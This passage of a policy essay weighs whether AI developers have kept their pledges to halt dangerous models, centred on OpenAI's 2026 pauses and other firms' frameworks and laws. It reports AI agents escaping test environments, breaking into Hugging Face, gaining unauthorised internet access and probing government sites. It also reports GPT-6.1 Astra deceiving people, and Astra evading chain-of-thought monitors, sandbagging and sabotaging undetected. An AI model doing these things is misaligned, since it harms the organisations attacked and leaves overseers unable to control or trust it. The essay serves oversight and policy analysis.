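OpenAI first became known for holding back a model in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text, and OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and two graduate students had already built a copy. OpenAI had not promised in advance to withhold such a model and had no product to sell, so the episode is weak evidence of whether companies keep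 such pledges.

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, first without safeguards and then with them. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing it if that rating was critical.

### The rules of April 2025

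The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels. A model is *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Area | High | Critical |
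|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can be connected to equipment that makes one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
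| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development, even if it plans no release, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous inside the company too. Someone could steal it, or it could attack something without instructions.

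In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done as of April 2025. On a literal reading, the halt ends when OpenAI finishes writing the standard. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI presumably has to implement the standard as well. But the framework sets no minimum for the standard, so OpenAI sets the condition for its own restart.

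OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it has chosen in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Experts may then investigate further. OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a high score does not settle the matter in the way a seismometer reading did in Lancashire.

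OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In a drug trial, a committee similarly advises and the sponsor decides, but this group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. It is also told to try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours continuing work. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, which would make it harder for management to hide a warning.

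The escape clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, but only if it can rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is much narrower than Anthropic's current allowance for competition. OpenAI did not invoke it when announcing its decisions about Astra.

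The company also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with Californian and European law, and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

### The halts of July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters, the large groups of computers it uses for experiments. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. The pause was an emergency measure and came late. In its technical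 report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Astra had no part in the break-in, but it triggered the framework. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is a demanding standard for a company to apply to itself. Anthropic had applied it to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but it had its safeguards ready.

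Because some of its safeguards were not ready, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the work that did. A strict reader could object that the framework's wording is "halt further development", with no exception for secure work. OpenAI could reply that the halt lasts only until it has specified Critical safeguards, and that it listed stricter controls in the same announcement, including isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether those controls met a Critical standard, because the framework had not defined one.

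Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the delay could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had gone further and halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and a significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused. Reinforcement learning is an obvious stage to stop because a capable model may work with tools, sensitive systems and network connections during it, and can do damage before training ends.

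OpenAI gave no dates for the two weeks, but it wrote about them in the past tense on 18 August, which suggests they were over by then. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, says training resumed on 28 August. The later date could refer to some work that was still on hold, but OpenAI's announcement does not make this clear.

The cause is uncertain too. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI did not say how many of the affected models it thought might be Critical, so it is hard to tell how much of the halt the framework required.

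OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the company had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in, an estimate that does not include the cost of pausing. Monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI put it at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored, or about one extra chip for every five running a monitored model.

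The new monitoring system came with the most exact stopping rule in any of these announcements. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies only to individual training runs and tests, so it would not stop a whole programme.

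Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". Anthropic, which would delay its own pretraining in November, said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

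### What changed before GPT-6 Astra came out

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. The halt probably delayed the release by fewer than 27 days, since the model was still in development in early August. In *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, its first model to do so.

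Before the release, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted the copies saved during training and began monitoring its full sequences of actions and reasoning. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days, while only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

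The protections appear to have improved. According to OpenAI's figures, given in the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July incident, Sol probed neighbouring servers 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

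That is a large gain, but 8.5 per cent of the attempts still succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, someone who made ten would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can cut off anyone it catches, so this is only a rough guide to what a persistent user might achieve.

One of OpenAI's protections had become weaker. The company monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces while working on a task. OpenAI reported that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mainly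 from tests where people had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol overall. OpenAI disclosed this serious problem but released Astra before solving it.

The company also reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes simulations published on 28 September by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, because the two organisations ran different tests and Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation. Customers had already been using the model for weeks when the institute published its results.

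OpenAI's safety overview lists the new measures and compares Astra with Sol, but gives no minimum level of protection that Astra had to meet before release. Doing better than Sol is not an adequate test on its own, because a mistake by a more capable model can do more harm. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level, but one appeared to reach it first, and on 18 August the company was still planning the revision. Anthropic had similarly failed to define its fourth safety level by the time it had promised.

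### The September halt

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave this as the reason for the next halt. The halt covered reinforcement learning and the company's own use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

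The length of the pause is slightly uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days, so the halt would have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident. An Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead places the decision on or just after Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. If Radar Digital has the dates right, the halt began five days before the public heard of it.

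OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This made safety the condition for restarting, but the only test was the company's own confidence. OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

On 23 October, about three weeks after the restart, OpenAI publicly explained how it had satisfied itself that training could resume. *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training and testing its frontier models in offline environments and using its strongest models to attack the barriers. Those models found several weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. The test was evidently serious, since it found faults that OpenAI had reason to hope were not there. It also suggests that the safeguards in place since August, which OpenAI had relied on when it resumed training, were not enough to contain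 its models.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, with training still halted, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

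Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It deceived people more readily than earlier models and was more likely to do things it wasn't supposed to in order to finish a task. A model with both faults is hard to oversee because it may exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did.

The decision came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults, so it gave up this version and some time but kept the result of the most expensive stage of training.

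Jackson doubted that the announcement was a bid for publicity, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI had also just launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month, so it was already getting plenty of attention. Jackson still expected the accusation, which a sceptic might make because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive.

### Which halts the framework required

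| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Cost | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet in research clusters, July | The Hugging Face break-in | Partly restored soon; the rest over several weeks | Delayed research | OpenAI judges each piece of work safe |
| Work on Astra with weaker security, from 7 August | Possible Critical hacking ability | Much of it still paused on 18 August | Delayed research; new security systems | The work meets the stricter controls |
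| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, disclosed 18 August | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Lost training time; more monitoring | Safer environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, disclosed 18 August | The same | Still on hold on 18 August | A later start | Better evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
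| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | About 11 days | Lost training time; staff without the best models | OpenAI is confident in its added safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results on alignment tests | Permanent for this version | The planned October launch | None; later models use the same base |

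OpenAI made the decision in every case. Only the pause in work on Astra has a clear basis in the framework. The company had published the rule years before, paused the work when it thought a model might have met the rule's condition, and cited the framework at the time.

Even here the framework was probably not the only cause. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff gave a presentation at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, the day before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the conference that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The break-in had therefore already prompted a slowdown, and OpenAI might have tightened the security around Astra without any framework. But the framework gave OpenAI a reason to single out a model that was not involved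 in the incident, and to act before it did any damage.

The July and September halts followed incidents. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to stop training in the meantime. In September OpenAI did more than the framework required, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview.

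The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misaligned models as well as malicious users, and one way to protect against a misaligned model is to show that it reliably follows instructions. That would be harder to show for a model that deceives people and exceeds its authority, and Astra's predecessor had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI could therefore have rejected Astra under the framework. But Jain attributed the decision to the model's results on alignment tests, and "the bar" it missed does not correspond to a published score.

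The pause in work on Astra meets the five requirements for honouring a pledge fairly well. OpenAI made the promise in public beforehand, the condition was met, OpenAI gave something up by stopping, and the pledge was at least part of the reason it stopped. But OpenAI had promised to halt further development, and it halted only the less secure part of that work and released the model within a month. It is fair to say that OpenAI honoured the pledge in part, provided that the controls it adopted count as the Critical standard that the framework called for.

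### The complaint that OpenAI judged its own evidence

Most outside experts welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but did not think OpenAI should have been the one to make it. Jackson credited the company for the cancellation and its earlier pauses, but called it "incredibly worrying" that a private firm was making such decisions. His objection applies even if OpenAI decided correctly. A company earns more by having the best model, so a good decision in September does not guarantee another when the competition is closer.

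Jackson also had reasons to distrust OpenAI in particular. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it did not tell officials for weeks after its agents gained access to Australian government medical data. It may well be late to disclose unfavourable test results too.

Several academics took a similar view in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies were willing to stop a release, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how they make these decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying fault. His warning matters especially for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI intended to build on the same base. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that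 anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments to write enforceable rules. Barez warned that if AI developers rely on outside evaluators, companies might capture the process for their own benefit.

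In OpenAI's defence, it knows its models better than anyone and found these faults itself, and an outsider with poor access might have missed them. The framework allows outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. For Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations, but it did not give them any say over whether work resumed.

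### The revision of the framework

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the existing framework mostly dated from 2023, when models at the Critical level were still hypothetical. The main gap OpenAI identified was in training. It had designed many of its safeguards for a model's release, but the dangers of 2026 had appeared during research.

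In its guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. This would change the burden of proof. Training would wait until somebody had made the case for it, whereas under the 2025 framework it may continue until somebody finds that a model has reached or is likely to reach a threshold.

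The proposal was not yet binding. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, and acknowledged that each new level of AI ability makes a rigorous case harder to write. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, meanwhile called for safety standards common to all developers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current protections at each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

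The restart on 1 October came three days after OpenAI proposed the guidelines, which cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI published an account of the restart three weeks later, but it dealt mainly with containment, so outsiders still could not tell whether the company had met the rest of the guidelines.

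## What Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have promised

OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra under a rule it had published in advance. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have their own rules. In 2024 all four (Google DeepMind through its parent, Google) signed a joint promise that is stricter than most of what they have written since.

### The Seoul clause

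On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted voluntary commitments. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

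The clause covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company writes its own framework for carrying out the clause, chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have stayed below them. A company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop. The signatories agreed to take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but those outsiders cannot overrule the companies. The signatories may also change their approach, as long as they explain the change in public.

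### Microsoft's promise to pause

Microsoft comes closest to repeating the Seoul clause. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) commits the company to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The pause would have no set end date and would last until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk".

Microsoft rates its most advanced models as low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, hacking and autonomy. If a model's risk is high or critical before safeguards are applied, it must fall to medium or low before release. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft screens models during pretraining, after pretraining, after later training and before release, so it could in principle discover a danger early enough to stop development partway through.

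The rule works fairly well for weapons, since Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about them. It works less well for autonomy, where a model is high-risk if it can complete general tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level. Customers pay for these abilities, so Microsoft could hardly reduce the risk to medium without making the product much less useful. It would be under pressure to conclude that other precautions were enough, and it could do so because its assessment may take account of safeguards outside the model and of how much the model adds to existing tools.

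In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control to the dangers it tracks but set no thresholds for it. The company is still researching how to test for this danger and how much of it to accept. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has been much more definite. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), he said in an interview that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". In a fuller version of the interview from Bloomberg (2025), he began that sentence with a condition, "Until we can prove that it will remain safe".

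Suleyman's promise puts the burden of proof on Microsoft. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, so taken literally, the promise would require Microsoft to stop work on any system whose safety was seriously in question. Suleyman thought this position was new to the industry, although sixteen companies, including Microsoft, had signed a similar commitment in Seoul.

A year later he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). This is an opinion about what AI companies should do, whereas the earlier remark was a promise on Microsoft's behalf. Neither statement is in the framework, and Microsoft has yet to choose a test that would show whether a model might run away.

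### Meta's change at critical risk

Meta linked its first framework, published in 2025, to the Seoul commitments. Under that framework, Meta was to stop developing a model if it reached critical risk, the highest of three levels. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "more rigorous version". In this new document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the response to critical risk is "Develop with Mitigations".

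Meta has weakened its old rule, under which a halt was the standard response to critical risk. It may now continue developing a critical model, but only if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Until then, work on the model should stop.

Meta is also inconsistent about how much protection is enough. Its table of thresholds allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the accompanying explanation requires moderate risk or lower. For a critical model, Meta promises tighter control of the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". More oddly, it attaches no such condition to the level below. Perhaps Meta means only that the strictest measures are the most expensive, but the rule as written lets cost limit the protection of its most dangerous models.

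Meta concedes that the access limits a critical model needs are incompatible with active development, because a team has to be able to work on the model. It is therefore hard to see how "Develop with Mitigations" would work in practice, which is a reason to think that work on a critical model would stop for a while.

Meta's thresholds cover a catastrophe only if its effects would be immediate or irreversible and nobody could cause it without general-purpose AI. Meta uses separate safety procedures for harms that build up gradually, so those harms would not trigger the framework's rule on development.

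The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model its level. The director works under the chief AI officer, so the director's judgment is not fully independent.

### Google DeepMind's test of acceptable risk

Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), contains no explicit promise to halt training. The company defines critical capability levels, each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. One is the ability to do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

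Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model at a critical level goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The company does not identify this body. It requires a written safety case at this stage, though it may give a few trusted testers access before it has fully assessed the model's abilities.

Google DeepMind sets a lower standard for continuing to develop a model, requiring adequate security for the weights but no safeguards against misuse. It recommends a level of security for each kind of danger but may accept less, for instance if its security matches what other developers give similar models. It could therefore keep developing a model able to automate AI research with only the security that other developers use for similar models.

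Google DeepMind also considers other companies' models when deciding whether to release its own. It argues that releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one with few safeguards is already public. This is reasonable, since withholding one of two equivalent models does little to protect the public, but every developer can reason the same way. Once two companies have released poorly protected models, each can cite the other's as a reason not to improve its safeguards. Google DeepMind does not commit to announcing such a decision or to keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's, both of which OpenAI promises in its own exception for competitors.

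*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, judged the new framework an improvement overall but found its governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited. In that section, a single paragraph, the company calls its internal governance "well-established and comprehensive" but names no officer or committee.

### xAI's two numbers

For a time, xAI was the only one of the four companies to set numerical limits. In August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. In that test, testers establish a model's beliefs by asking it neutral questions, then pressure it to lie and compare the answers.

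A limit of one in two is lenient, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, made the more basic objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

xAI (2025) kept both limits in its December revision, but noted that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risks that a test had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that would help defenders more than attackers if only trusted users had it. The example is reasonable, but the clause was not confined to it.

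In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped both numerical limits, although it had written in both 2025 versions that it planned to add more thresholds. It now "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This is closer to the Seoul clause in one respect, because it also covers development, while the old limits applied only to release. But outsiders can't check what xAI finds acceptable, as they could in principle have checked a model against the old limits.

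| Company | Trigger | Decider | What stops | Escape clause | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level, with remaining risk judged unacceptable | An unnamed "governance function" | Release; development only by implication | Similar public models with weak safeguards can make the risk acceptable | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Critical risk without proven safeguards | Chief AI officer; director of alignment and risk | Development and release | Security only as far as "commercially practicable" | 2, April 2026 |
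| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Development and release | None for competitors, but the assessment may count tools already available | February 2026 |
| xAI | Risks it does not find acceptable | xAI itself | Development, release and use | Overall judgement can outweigh a test result | June 2026 |

### What "will", "intend" and "may" commit a company to

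Microsoft writes that it "will pause", so it would break a promise if its condition for pausing were met and it carried on. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk. xAI could shut the system down even if it had no policy, and because it wrote "may", it would not breach the policy by leaving the system on.

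A company that says it "intends", "plans" or "aims" to do something is stating its current intention. If it was sincere and later changes its mind, it hasn't strictly broken a promise. xAI's planned thresholds are an example, as is Google DeepMind's statement that it "aim[s] to share" information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated danger to the public. The Seoul text contains both statements of intention and commitments. Its signatories agreed to describe the processes they "intend to follow" when a model crosses a threshold, and used "commit" only for the extreme case.

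The difference between "if" and "only if" matters just as much. xAI promises to proceed *only if* the risks are acceptable, so it must stop when they are not. Google DeepMind writes that a model at a critical level will count as acceptable for further development *if* its security is adequate. The natural reading is that development would stop if security were inadequate, but strictly the company has not promised this.

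A firmly worded promise also needs a condition that somebody can check. xAI's "will only proceed" is worded as firmly as any sentence in the four documents, but it depends on what is "acceptable", and xAI decides that.

### How outsiders have scored the commitments

The deadline is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to check. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed in late 2025 that four of the original sixteen had still published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework concerned AI that runs on devices. The other ten companies had published frameworks, which makes eleven if Samsung counts. The ten include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, though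 xAI did not publish its finished framework until August 2025, about six months late.

Researchers who graded developers' frameworks as risk management found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed. The grades measure how well a company has written its promise, not whether it will keep it. But the low marks suggest that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had broken its promise. xAI moved towards the wording the graders had criticised when it replaced its numbers with "acceptable" in 2026.

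### Whether any of the four has stopped

None of these four companies is known to have announced a halt and cited its own threshold as the reason, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Developers also postpone models that perform poorly or that they lack the computing power to train and run, so a late or cancelled model is not evidence of such a halt.

Meta's 2025 rule is best classed as "rewritten before it was tested", since no Meta model is known to have reached the critical level before the company changed the rule. Public evidence suggests that the rules at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were "never triggered", but the significance of that depends on the quality of the testing.

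Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to give early warning. When a model reaches one, the company examines it and draws up a response. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may adjust the alert threshold, which is sensible if the threshold was set too low. Cuadrilla similarly argued that its earthquake limit in Lancashire was too low, but it had to persuade a regulator, whereas Google DeepMind can change its alert thresholds itself.

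xAI has provided the fullest public test of a numerical limit. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April while the limits were still in force, reports dishonesty rates on a modified version of MASK. The rate was 43 per cent for Grok 4, not far below the limit of 50 per cent, and 27 per cent for Grok 4.20. xAI's newest tested model was therefore well below the limit when the company abandoned it twelve weeks later, so xAI was probably not trying to avoid a halt.

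The other limit, one in twenty, is harder to assess because xAI gave no figure to compare with it. The company reported only that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The true rate may well have been low enough, but nobody outside the company could confirm that from the card.

The card also supports the complaint that MASK measures the wrong thing. Grok 4.20 was further inside its safety limit than Grok 4, and xAI thought it might be more honest because it had become better at following instructions. The same improvement made the model more willing to help with misuse when its operator's standing instructions encouraged this, a danger the limit did not cover. In xAI's tests of that situation, the rate of violations rose from 16 per cent for Grok 4 to 32 per cent for Grok 4.20.

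On a test of practical virology, Grok 4.20 scored 54 per cent against 22 per cent for human experts, though xAI cautioned that specialists in the exact subject of a question would probably do better. The company also wrote that the model did worse than people at planning genetic cloning, but its table shows the model ahead, by 67 per cent to 60. No published threshold depended on either score. xAI concluded that, with safeguards, the model did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations", and released it with filters on dangerous biology and chemistry questions. If each model only has to meet that standard, the risk can rise a little with every release without any release failing.

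## Halts decided by governments and required by law

xAI alone decides whether the risks from Grok are acceptable, and other developers' frameworks mostly leave that decision with the company too. Governments have begun to take over part of it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the European Commission can require one to withdraw a model from sale. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic, which responded by switching off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world.

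### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law does not set the thresholds or require anyone to stop on reaching one.

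SB 53 can therefore force a halt only where the developer has promised one. If a company's framework requires it to stop work on a certain kind of model and it carries on, the state attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The smallest company covered takes in that much revenue in less than 18 hours. A court might have to decide whether a month of forbidden training counts as one violation or many, but the fine would seldom exceed the cost of a long halt. The embarrassment of being sued might matter more to a company than the fine.

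A developer can also weaken its framework first. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a natural reading, a company could delete a promise to pause, continue training, and publish the change up to 30 days later, though the attorney general might argue that the old version binds it until the new one is published. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so the company could not claim that the promise still stood.

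A company also does not have to put its promise in the document that the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance document separate from their better-known safety policies. A developer could try to keep its promise outside the law by putting it only in a voluntary policy, though a court could still find that the policy counts as part of the legal framework.

New York came closer to requiring a halt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so the state would not have had to rely on the companies' own promises. But Hochul had signed on condition that the legislature amend the Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version she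 signed in March 2026 omits the prohibition. It also omits the requirement for a yearly independent audit and special protection for employees who report dangers.

The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly copies California's. The text on the New York State Senate website has the same rule on changing a framework, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses and owners, but not whether the model is safe.

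Both states require developers to report serious incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, but it does not have to turn the model off. New York's Department of Financial Services could tighten that state's rules because it has broad power to write regulations under the Act, a power California's agency lacks. But President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws and has asked Congress to override them. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as prime targets.

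### What the European Union can stop

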